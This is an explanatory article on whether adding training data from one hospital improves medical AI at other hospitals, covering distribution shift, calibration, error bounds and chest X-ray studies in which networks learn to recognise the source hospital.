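# Does more training data from one population make AI reliable in another?

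## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of medical AI train their models on scans or records from particular hospitals. Other hospitals often then use these models, but their patients, machines and record-keeping differ, and the models tend to perform worse there. Developers usually try to improve a weak model by adding training data. If the model will be used at other hospitals, it may matter a good deal where the extra data comes from.

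Suppose a hospital group has built a model for reading chest scans and wants the model to work at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The group can afford either to label 100,000 more of its own scans or to obtain 5,000 labeled scans from elsewhere. Labeling its own scans would increase data scale, the number of training examples from any source. Obtaining the outside scans would add far less to scale but would increase data diversity, the number and variety of populations or situations that the examples come from. A population here means the people, places and working practices behind a set of data, so two hospitals in one city can be different populations. The question is whether enough data from the group's own hospitals can substitute for data from elsewhere.

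In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) treat the two needs as separate obstacles: "data scarcity", a shortage of labeled examples, and "data mismatch", a difference between the lab's data and the clinic's. The 100,000 scans plainly help with scarcity, but it is much less clear that they do anything about mismatch.

The 5,000 scans may not be the better choice either. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a common problem with models built on health records. A model does badly at a new site, meaning a hospital or health system with its own data. Its developers add that site's data to the training set, and performance there returns to the original level. At a third site, performance can still be close to random. A fair test of pooled training (training one model on the combined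 data of several sites) therefore uses a site outside the pool.

### Testing at home and elsewhere

Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the sites that supplied its training data, while external validation tests it on cases from other sites. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use "external" more loosely, so that it can also cover patients from a later period. The hospital group needs the strict sense, because results from next year's patients at its own hospitals would be little evidence of how the model performs at others.

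Most studies report the result of either test as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two patients with a disease scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

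This calculation uses only the order of the scores, which is a serious limitation. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. On 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no patient's estimated risk could then reach the 10 percent that doctors often use as the threshold for advanced surgery.

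Calibration, which the division by 100 destroys, is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent, about 10 in 100 should have the disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that were tested on data from 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771. It was still the worse model to use, because it overestimated risk while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20 percent, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 would select 110.

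### How populations differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The common classification sorts shifts by which part of the relationship between X and Y has changed, where X is the input (a scan, a set of lab results) and Y is the outcome or label.

Under covariate shift, the inputs differ but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, so P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, in the notation of *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Castro and colleagues describe a model that outlines brain tumors. Its developers train it on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of older patients, and then deploy it in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines and patients of other ages. The images look different, but a radiologist shown any one of them would presumably draw the same outline in either place. If only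 the patients differ, Castro and colleagues consider the model directly transferable, provided the training data covers the range of cases it will meet. They see no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from the training data. Collecting more scans from the 3-tesla machine would not add any from a 1.5-tesla machine.

Prevalence shift means the outcome is more common in one population than in another, so P(Y) differs between them. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, give the example of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Its developers used data from patients in secondary care, whom another doctor had already picked out as likely cases. Researchers later tested it in primary care, where clots are rarer.

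This kind of shift can leave a model's AUROC unchanged while making its predicted risks wrong. Suppose 20 percent of the training patients had a clot and 5 percent of the new ones do, and that clots otherwise look the same in both groups. The odds of a clot were 1 to 4 and are now 1 to 19, so the model overstates every patient's odds by a factor of 4.75. A patient with a predicted risk of 50 percent has an actual risk of about 17 percent. Since the factor is the same for everyone, the ranking of patients doesn't change. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the risks without new training examples, although Wan and colleagues point out that clinics seldom have a good estimate of it.

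Real populations rarely differ only in prevalence. In the clot example, sensitivity (the share of clots that the model caught) and specificity (the share of clot-free patients it cleared) also fell. A change in prevalence alone would leave both unchanged, so the two groups of patients probably differed in other ways as well. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a heart model developed on 5,677 patients with chest pain from 18 European and American centers, of whom 31 percent had obstructed coronary arteries. In Innsbruck, the figure was 44 percent of 4,888 patients. The higher prevalence alone would have made the predicted risks too low there, but they were too high, and too extreme at both ends, even though the model was developed on data from a broad range of centers. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration. For neural networks, the nearest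 equivalent is local fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on data from the site where it will be used.

Concept shift, in which the same input now implies a different outcome or calls for a different response, is the hardest of the three to repair, and no single correction factor fixes it. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that predicts death from Covid-19. If its training patients all fell ill before there was a vaccine, it would badly overestimate the risk of death once most people had been vaccinated. Concept shift can also come from the people who label the data. Two hospitals may grade the same scan on different scales, and a model trained at one of them will learn that hospital's scale, matching it more closely as it gets more data. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than recalibrating the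 labels or relabeling some of the data.

A well-known pneumonia model is close to an example of concept shift, though Lasko and colleagues argue that it belongs in a different category. In 1997, researchers trained it on hospital patients to predict who would survive with the usual care, and hoped to use it to decide who could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would send home some of the people in most danger. Lasko and colleagues call this applying a model to the wrong question, and they seem right that the data was not at fault. The label matters little for the choice between scale and diversity, because a million more records from the same wards would have shown the same high survival among asthma patients.

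A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but break down under harder, more realistic conditions. They suspect that shortcuts underlie many of deep learning's failures. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists some documented cases. Models have used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, but a drain is the treatment, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. In another dataset, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly.

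Lasko and colleagues object to calling this cheating. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why, and such information improves predictions at the home hospital. Internal validation therefore cannot expose a shortcut, because new cases from the same hospital contain the same drains and scanners.

### How often performance falls

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested deep learning algorithms for image-based diagnosis on external datasets. Of the 86 algorithms studied, 70 (81 percent) performed worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, and by at least 0.10 for 21 of those, as when an AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.80. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*,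 just under half of the algorithms changed by less than 0.05 in either direction, and about 5 percent gained 0.05 or more.

Other studies found similar results. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compared internal and external results in 77 studies and found that performance fell by an average of 6 percent on external data, ranging from a 4 percent improvement to a 44 percent loss. For health records, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found that AUROC fell by an average of 0.037, and by more than 0.05 in 49.5 percent of cases.

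These figures cover only models that were tested elsewhere, and most models never are. Rockenschaub and colleagues found external validation in 84 of 572 intensive care studies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found it in 40 of 213 studies from January 2018 to March 2026. Even that count is generous, because most of the 40 trained on one public benchmark and tested on another, such as the 2020 and 2021 editions of the same annual competition. Tests on patients from several independent hospitals were rare. None of the 213 studies reported, in a form the reviewers could extract, how much performance dropped on data from a different scanner or institution.

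Models that are tested externally may lose less performance than untested models would. Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that researchers who plan an external test build their models with it in mind. Some external scores also overstate how well a model works. The largest gain in the review by Yu and colleagues came from a public set of breast ultrasound images. The researchers who tested the algorithm said the set contained very straightforward examples.

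One finding in that review seems to bear directly on the hospital group's choice. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes Yu and colleagues as saying that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions behind it had a statistically significant effect on external performance. This is weak evidence against a benefit from either scale or diversity. The 86 algorithms dealt with different diseases in different parts of the body, and each was tested on its own external dataset, usually a small one. The studies differed so much that Yu and colleagues could not pool the results, and that much noise could easily hide a real benefit.

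The larger problem is that these counts come from comparing one finished model's scores in two places. They show that performance falls, but not whether more data of the same kind would have prevented it. The hospital group needs instead to compare two models, one trained with the extra home scans and one with the scans from elsewhere, by testing both at a hospital that supplied neither set.

The same drop of 0.05 could have several causes, and more home data might have helped with some of them. Lasko and colleagues think that a noticeable part of what passes for failure at new sites is really overfitting, in which a model relies on patterns that are in its training set by chance, and more home data is a good way to reduce it. In other cases the internal score was too high, for example because images of the same patient were in both the training set and the test set. The new hospital's patients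 may also be harder to predict. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest checking this by training a second model on the new hospital's data alone and seeing how well it does there. If the cause is a shortcut or a concept shift, another 100,000 home scans would repeat the same misleading pattern.

Language models raise the question because of how developers try to make them safe. A language model is a pretrained model (or foundation model), one that learns from a large general collection of data, here text, before developers adapt it to particular tasks. Safety training follows and is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and act as its developers intend. Much of it relies on preference data, which are human judgments of which of two or more answers is better. The examples often cover few languages, come from few annotators and are mostly conversational. Users may write in other languages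 or give the model agentic tasks, in which it takes a series of actions with tools instead of only answering. A developer with money for more safety data can collect more judgments of the kind it already has, or a smaller number from new languages, new annotators and new kinds of task. Concept shift is possible here too, since a request that deserves a plain answer in one country may call for a warning or a refusal in another.

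## What more data from one source can and cannot correct

Adding more patients from one hospital averages out the differences between patients, but not the differences between hospitals. How much the hospital group loses by labeling only its own scans therefore depends on how large each kind of difference is.

### Predicting one number at a new hospital

Suppose an analyst wants to predict the average hemoglobin level of patients at a hospital that has supplied no data. Hospitals' true averages vary around a common mean with variance τ² (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Within each hospital, patients' levels vary around that hospital's average with variance σ². The analyst has data on n patients from each of k other hospitals and uses the average level of all these patients as the prediction.

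The new hospital's own average differs from the common mean, which adds τ² to the expected squared error. The k hospitals in the data aren't perfectly typical either, and the average of k independent deviations with variance τ² has variance τ²/k. The analyst has also seen only kn patients, whose individual differences add σ²/(kn). These deviations are independent, so their variances add up:

expected squared error = τ² + τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

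If τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 4, a typical hospital's average is 0.2 grams per deciliter from the common mean, and a typical patient's value is 2 grams per deciliter from the hospital's average.

| Data | τ² | τ²/k | σ²/(kn) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hospital, 1,000 patients | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.084 |
| 1 hospital, 100,000 patients | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00004 | 0.080 |
| 20 hospitals, 50 patients each | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.046 |

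Collecting a hundred times as much data from one hospital reduces the error by about 5 percent, while spreading the original 1,000 patients over 20 hospitals reduces it by 45 percent. By the same arithmetic, the error would be about 0.043 if the hospital group's 5,000 outside scans came from 20 hospitals, with 250 from each. If all 5,000 came from one hospital, averaging that hospital with the group's own (treated here as a single site) would reduce the error only to about 0.06.

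Adding more hospitals does not reduce the first τ², because it comes from the new hospital's own deviation from the mean. Only data from the new hospital removes it. A sample of 50 of its patients would give an error of 4/50, or 0.08, the same as 100,000 patients from one other hospital. A sample of 1,000 would give an error of 0.004.

These results depend on τ². If it were 0.0001 instead of 0.04, 100,000 patients from one hospital would give an error of 0.00024, and the 20 small samples would give 0.0041, about 17 times as much. The formula also assumes that the new hospital is a random draw from the same pool as the others, so data from 20 American teaching hospitals may be of little use in predicting results at a rural clinic in another country.

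### A bound on the error at a new site

A diagnostic model estimates many quantities at once, and its errors don't add up so neatly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a more general result for yes-or-no predictions. Call the site that supplies the training data S (the source) and the site where the model will be used T (the target). For every rule h that the model could learn, with probability at least 1 − δ,

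error of h at T ≤ error of h at S + ½D + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

More labeled data from the source lowers the error at S, down to the best that this type of model can do there.

D is the divergence between the two sites. Any two rules that the model could have learned disagree on some fraction of scans at each site, and half of D is the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. For example, one rule might look for a collapsed lung and another for a chest drain. If they disagree on 2 percent of scans at the home site and 30 percent at the target site, half of D is at least 0.28. More scans from the home site would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but would not narrow the gap.

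The square-root term accounts for the developers having to estimate D from samples. In it, m′ is the number of unlabeled examples from each site, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the model's rules can be. The term shrinks as m′ grows, but increasing m′ requires more unlabeled examples from the target as well as the source.

Finally, λ is the lowest sum of errors at the two sites that any single rule can achieve. It is large under concept shift. If two hospitals see the same kinds of scans but label a tenth of them differently, any rule's errors at the two hospitals add up to at least 10 percent, however many scans either hospital collects. Developers can't estimate λ without labels from the target.

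The bound is an upper limit, often a loose one. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated it with Amazon reviews, training models on reviews of one type of product and using them to classify clothing reviews as positive or negative. For models trained on book or DVD reviews, the divergence estimate alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The estimates were useless as predictions of the error, but the error rose with the distance between product types, as the theory suggests.

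Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how much weight to give each source of data when some labeled target data is available. Using values close to those of the review experiment, they calculated that a developer with more than about 3,130 labeled target examples should ignore the source data, even an infinite amount of it. Because the source data is biased, it can reduce the error only to some positive constant, and with that many target examples, the target data alone does better.

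Their extension to several sources measures the divergence between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources. A mixture can resemble the target more closely than any single source does. This is a reason to train on diverse sources, and the hemoglobin formula doesn't capture it.

### A group's own data and everyone else's

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, tried to measure how far one group's data can stand in for another's. They trained models on mixtures of two groups, varied the size of each, and fitted this law to the error on each group:

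error on group g ≈ A/n_g^p + B/n^q + C

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. A, B and C are constants fitted separately for each group, and C is the error that no amount of data removes.

The exponent p describes how quickly the first part of the error falls as the group's own data grows, and q describes how quickly the second part falls as the total amount of data grows. Halving the first part takes 2^(1/p) times as much data from the group, which is 4 times as much if p is 0.5 and 32 times if p is 0.2.

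In one of their datasets, the model classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and error is measured as 1 minus the AUROC. For patients aged 55 or over, p was 0.20 and B was nearly zero, so images of younger patients hardly helped. For younger patients, p was 0.13, q was 0.30 and B was well above zero, so images of older patients did help. Apparently, one group's data can substitute for another's without the reverse being true. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values, since very different parameters can fit the same results.

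The law applies only above a minimum group size, which was 200 images for the skin lesions. For a group with no training data, the first part would be infinite, so the law gives no prediction for a hospital outside the training set. A simpler case from Rolf and colleagues helps explain why. In it, two groups share the same relation between features and outcome but have different baselines. Data from either group helps to estimate the shared relation, but estimating a group's baseline requires data from that group. The baseline corresponds to the new hospital's deviation in the hemoglobin example.

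Extra data from other groups can hurt performance, though the law also assumes it never does. Leaving out the largest skin-image study, which contained only benign lesions, raised the AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) supports the idea that groups differ in how much they need their own data. Across several datasets and models, a group's share of the training data was crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others. How clearly the model's internal representations separated the groups predicted whether that share mattered.

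### When more data from home is enough

The case for more source data is strongest under pure covariate shift, where the correct label for an input doesn't depend on the site. Castro and colleagues noted that the training data must still cover the range of cases the model will be used on. If it does, and the model is flexible enough to learn the correct rule, more source data can be sufficient.

If no kind of case is more than ten times as common at the target as at the source, the model's error rate at the target can't be more than ten times its error rate at the source. If more source data cuts the error rate at the source from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the maximum at the target falls from 20 percent to 1 percent. Larger datasets also contain more rare cases. If 1 in 100 source patients resembles the typical target patient, a dataset of 100,000 scans includes about 1,000 from such patients.

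The divergence D could still be large here, so the bound from Ben-David and colleagues may be much too pessimistic. In the hemoglobin example, the relevant τ² is the difference between hospitals that remains after the model accounts for its inputs, which is zero under pure covariate shift.

Experiments on photographs once seemed to show that models that improve on data from their training source generally improve on data from other sources too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on test sets from the training source and from elsewhere. For many pairs of datasets, the results fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted on a scale stretched near 0 and 100 percent. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a newly collected imitation of it, a line explained 99.7 percent of the variation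 among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, a line explained 98.4 percent.

Miller and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, ranging from 1 to 80 percent of the data. Models trained on more photographs did better on both test sets, but their external accuracy improved only as much as the gain in internal accuracy predicted. Pretraining on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, changed the relationship between internal and external accuracy for photographs from wildlife cameras, but not for satellite images.

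They offer a simple mathematical model that produces such a line. In one of their simulations, the line has a slope of 0.7 on the stretched scale, so an AI model with 95 percent internal accuracy would get about 87.5 percent externally, and one with 99 percent would get about 95 percent. The mathematics assumes that the direction in which the data shifts is unrelated to what the AI model learned. A shortcut breaks that assumption, because the shift then affects a feature that the AI model relies on.

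### Where the line breaks

Hospital data was already an exception in 2021, when Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between internal and external accuracy on Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue slides from several hospitals. Models with 95 percent internal accuracy got anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at a hospital that had supplied no training data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports a milder case, in which six types of model had internal accuracies between 94.5 and 95.6 percent, too close to tell apart, but differed on external scans. Images that also appeared in the training data partly inflated the internal figures.

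Some medical results do fit the earlier pattern. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 types of model on 15 tasks, including predicting sepsis, death in intensive care and readmission to hospital. The correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.81 across all the tasks, but some of that presumably reflects tasks that are easy everywhere. The three hospital tasks also compared patients by length of stay, type of insurance or source of admission, not by hospital. The drop in accuracy was closely related to the change in how often the outcome occurred.

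Later work suggests that the line depends on which shifts researchers test. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that benchmarks have implicitly concentrated on covariate shift, and that findings from them can fail under concept shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and finds that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks it examines still show a line, so it concludes that those benchmarks are poor tests of robustness to shortcuts.

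Models that are more accurate on data from their training source can even be less accurate elsewhere. Teney, Lin and colleagues found this on several real-world datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause it.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest medical test, reported in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect abnormal findings, then tested them on a fifth collection of about 71,000 images. Accuracy on the original four collections correlated with accuracy on the whole fifth collection at 0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 images from the fifth, the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions,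 including some affecting the lining of the lungs.

The researchers picked those 55,000 images with an algorithm that searched for a negative correlation, so a hospital should not expect −0.60 from its patients in general. The reversal is not just an artifact of the search, because it also appeared in models that had played no part in choosing the images, while random subsets kept the positive correlation. The experiment shows that models with better internal scores can do worse on many patients. But all the models for a given test had the same training data, so the experiment doesn't show that adding home scans causes the worse results. Miller and colleagues varied the amount of data, but not on hospital images.

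In the 2026 study *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, models chose which of two tissue images was more similar to a reference image. Models pretrained specifically on tissue slides were right 63 to 69 percent of the time when all three images came from one institution. When only the wrong choice came from the same institution as the reference, they were right 18 to 44 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They had apparently learned to treat slides from the same institution as alike, even when the tissue was different. General models trained on both text and images lost less accuracy.

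## Chest X-ray models tested at other hospitals

Chest X-ray models, like pathology models, can detect which institution produced an image. Researchers have studied this problem in most detail on chest X-rays because several hospitals have released large collections, which makes it easy to train a model on one and test it on another.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what was to their knowledge the first test of whether neural networks for radiology work at outside hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and Indiana University's patient care network 3,807. They trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both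 together, and kept Indiana for testing. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia, with 95 percent confidence intervals for Indiana:

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

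The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell by 0.085 at NIH. The NIH network's performance dropped even though NIH had supplied 2.6 times as many images. This isn't a clean test of scale, though, because Mount Sinai had far more images showing pneumonia, 14,515 against 1,353 at NIH.

The NIH images also seem to be harder, or their labels worse, since even the network trained there reached only 0.750. The two losses look different under Rockenschaub and colleagues' check, which compares an outside model with one trained on the new hospital's own data. On Mount Sinai's images, the network trained at NIH scored 0.107 lower than the one trained at Mount Sinai, while on NIH's images the Mount Sinai network scored only 0.033 lower than the NIH one.

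Within each hospital, the pooled network was no better than the network trained there alone, so its score of 0.931 does not show a large improvement. It scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai, against 0.802 for the local network, and 0.733 at NIH, against 0.750.

### How a network learns the hospital

A model can have an AUROC of 0.931 on two hospitals combined and a much lower one on each hospital alone, because the combined AUROC also counts pairs of patients from different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH. At those rates, about 73 percent of the pairs include a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. In about 25 percent, both patients come from the same hospital, and in the remaining 2 percent, the NIH patient has pneumonia and the Mount Sinai patient doesn't.

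A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUROC of about 0.86. It ranks 73 percent of the pairs correctly and 2 percent incorrectly, and does no better than chance on the 25 percent from the same hospital. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861. The pooled network combined something like it with a moderate ability to detect pneumonia. Given its scores within each hospital, it must have ranked about 98 percent of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach 0.931. Ranking those pairs correctly is of little use to a doctor at Mount Sinai, who needs to tell which patients at that hospital have pneumonia.

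A network can only do this if the image reveals the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95 percent of NIH images, 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images and 96 percent of Indiana images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Other parts of the image also revealed the hospital, so covering the marker would not have been enough. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

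A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals can identify the source hospital more easily than it can detect pneumonia. It can therefore reduce its training errors quickly by starting from each hospital's usual rate of pneumonia and adjusting for how the lungs look. Those rates are irrelevant at a third hospital, but the network's predictions will still rise or fall depending on which of the two hospitals the new images resemble.

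Even a model trained only on Mount Sinai's data could learn to treat the type of scanner as a sign of pneumonia. The hospital's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable X-ray scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified which of the two departments each of 6,254 test images came from. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 percent on the inpatient wards and 32.8 percent in the emergency department.

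### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on held-out images with the same split and on Indiana's images. The third column below is the AUROC that sorting by hospital alone would achieve, calculated from the prevalences.

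| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Sorting by hospital | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

All five sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences. As the gap between the hospitals widened in either direction, internal scores rose and scores at Indiana fell. The network with the best internal score did worst at Indiana, so a developer choosing by internal validation would have picked it.

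The experiment's main weakness is that Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The intervals for the worst and best Indiana scores overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819). The experiment is strong evidence that unequal prevalence inflates internal scores, but much weaker evidence that it makes a model worse at a third hospital.

The pooled network's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is statistically significant, but much of it comes from the inflated starting score. The pooled network still had the highest Indiana score of the three (0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725), although the confidence intervals overlap. The study does not show that pooling hurt patients in Indiana, and it may have helped them. The two single-hospital networks had no significant drop at Indiana, but with only 39 cases there, a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected.

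The experiment could not remove other differences between the hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also came from software that counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH or Indiana. Some of the apparent difference in prevalence is therefore concept shift, because the same label meant different things at different hospitals.

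### When a second hospital makes things worse

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied pooling with far more data, about 650,000 chest X-rays from four public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH images, and PadChest from Spain. The nine labels were seven diseases, "any" of the seven, and "no finding". For each label, the researchers trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both on new images from both hospitals. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions to each, and nine labels gave 108 settings.

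Their measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest share of correct answers in any of four groups of test images (patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals). Suppose a network is right about 95 percent of the patients without the disease at each hospital, 80 percent of those with it at the first hospital and 30 percent of those with it at the second. Its worst-group accuracy is 30 percent. If the disease is rare, its overall accuracy would still be above 90 percent, even though it would miss most cases at the second hospital.

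Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings. This is surprising because the test data also included images from that hospital, so the addition made the training data more like the test data. A developer training a model for a third hospital would not have this advantage.

The combined datasets were also larger, which should have helped. When Compton and colleagues cut each one down to the size of the original, worst-group accuracy fell in 51 percent of settings, so replacing some of the home hospital's images with another hospital's was about as likely to hurt the worst group as to help it. The larger size had therefore helped, though apparently not very much.

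Compton and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the hospital shortcut. For example, edema, or fluid in the lungs, was present in 26 percent of the Stanford images and 2 percent of the NIH images. A network that predicts edema for every Stanford image and no edema for every NIH image is correct for Stanford patients with edema and NIH patients without it, who make up the shortcut group. It is wrong for Stanford patients without edema and NIH patients with it, who make up the leftover group.

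In 37 of the 47 failures, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group, as we would expect if the second hospital's images teach the network the hospital rule. Accuracy should not fall in either group if the images teach it more about what edema looks like. The group with the lowest accuracy was among the leftovers in 44 of the 47 failures, but this is weaker evidence because the same was true in 48 of the 61 settings where the second hospital did no harm.

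Some of the losses may come from the cutoff between yes and no, which affects accuracy but not AUROC. If the second hospital has few cases of a disease, a network trained on both hospitals may predict lower risks for everyone and miss more cases at both, even if it can't tell the hospitals apart. Compton and colleagues found that for most diseases, the rarer the disease was at the added hospital compared with the original one, the more the addition hurt. Both the cutoff and the shortcut would produce this pattern, but the cutoff explains less well why accuracy would move in opposite directions in the shortcut and leftover groups.

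Adding a hospital's data to the training set nearly always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and seldom helped with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varied widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on which hospital an X-ray came from when the disease is hard to see. Pneumonia was harder for these networks, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16 percent, compared with 36 percent for cardiomegaly.

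### Balancing the prevalence

If unequal prevalence creates the shortcut, an obvious remedy is to equalize prevalence. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images without the disease from the hospital where the disease was rarer, until the rates matched.

The balanced pair did better than the unbalanced pair in 45 of the 47 failures, but better than a single hospital's data in only 33. In the other 14, the developer should still have left out the second hospital's data. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where adding the second hospital's data had not hurt.

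One reason a model trained on balanced data from two hospitals can do worse than a model trained on one hospital's data is that balancing discards images. PadChest, a Spanish dataset, has about 100,000 images, and 1.2 percent of them show edema. To match Stanford's 26 percent, a developer would have to discard about 95,000 of them. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, balanced pairs did worse than a single hospital in 16 percent of settings, down from 27 percent.

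The problem in the remaining 16 percent is more fundamental. Balancing makes the disease equally common at both hospitals, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the disease on its own, but it can still help in combination with the image. If one hospital's machine makes all lungs look slightly whiter, a faint white patch is more suspicious in an image from the other hospital, so a network can still gain from detecting the hospital. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that balancing can fail when images reveal the hospital only imperfectly. In their experiments, it failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital could be identified from the atelectasis networks' internal representations 93 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for other networks.

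### Whether current models still encode the hospital

Chest X-rays contain information that can reveal which hospital they came from. Compton and colleagues found that an 8-by-8-pixel square from the center of an X-ray was enough to identify which of four hospitals it came from 73 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, later repeated the task on the same four collections after converting all the images to one format and size. Their best network was right 99.3 percent of the time with the top corners, where markers and text usually appear, blacked out, and 99.0 percent of the time with everything removed except the heart, the lungs and the vessels between them.

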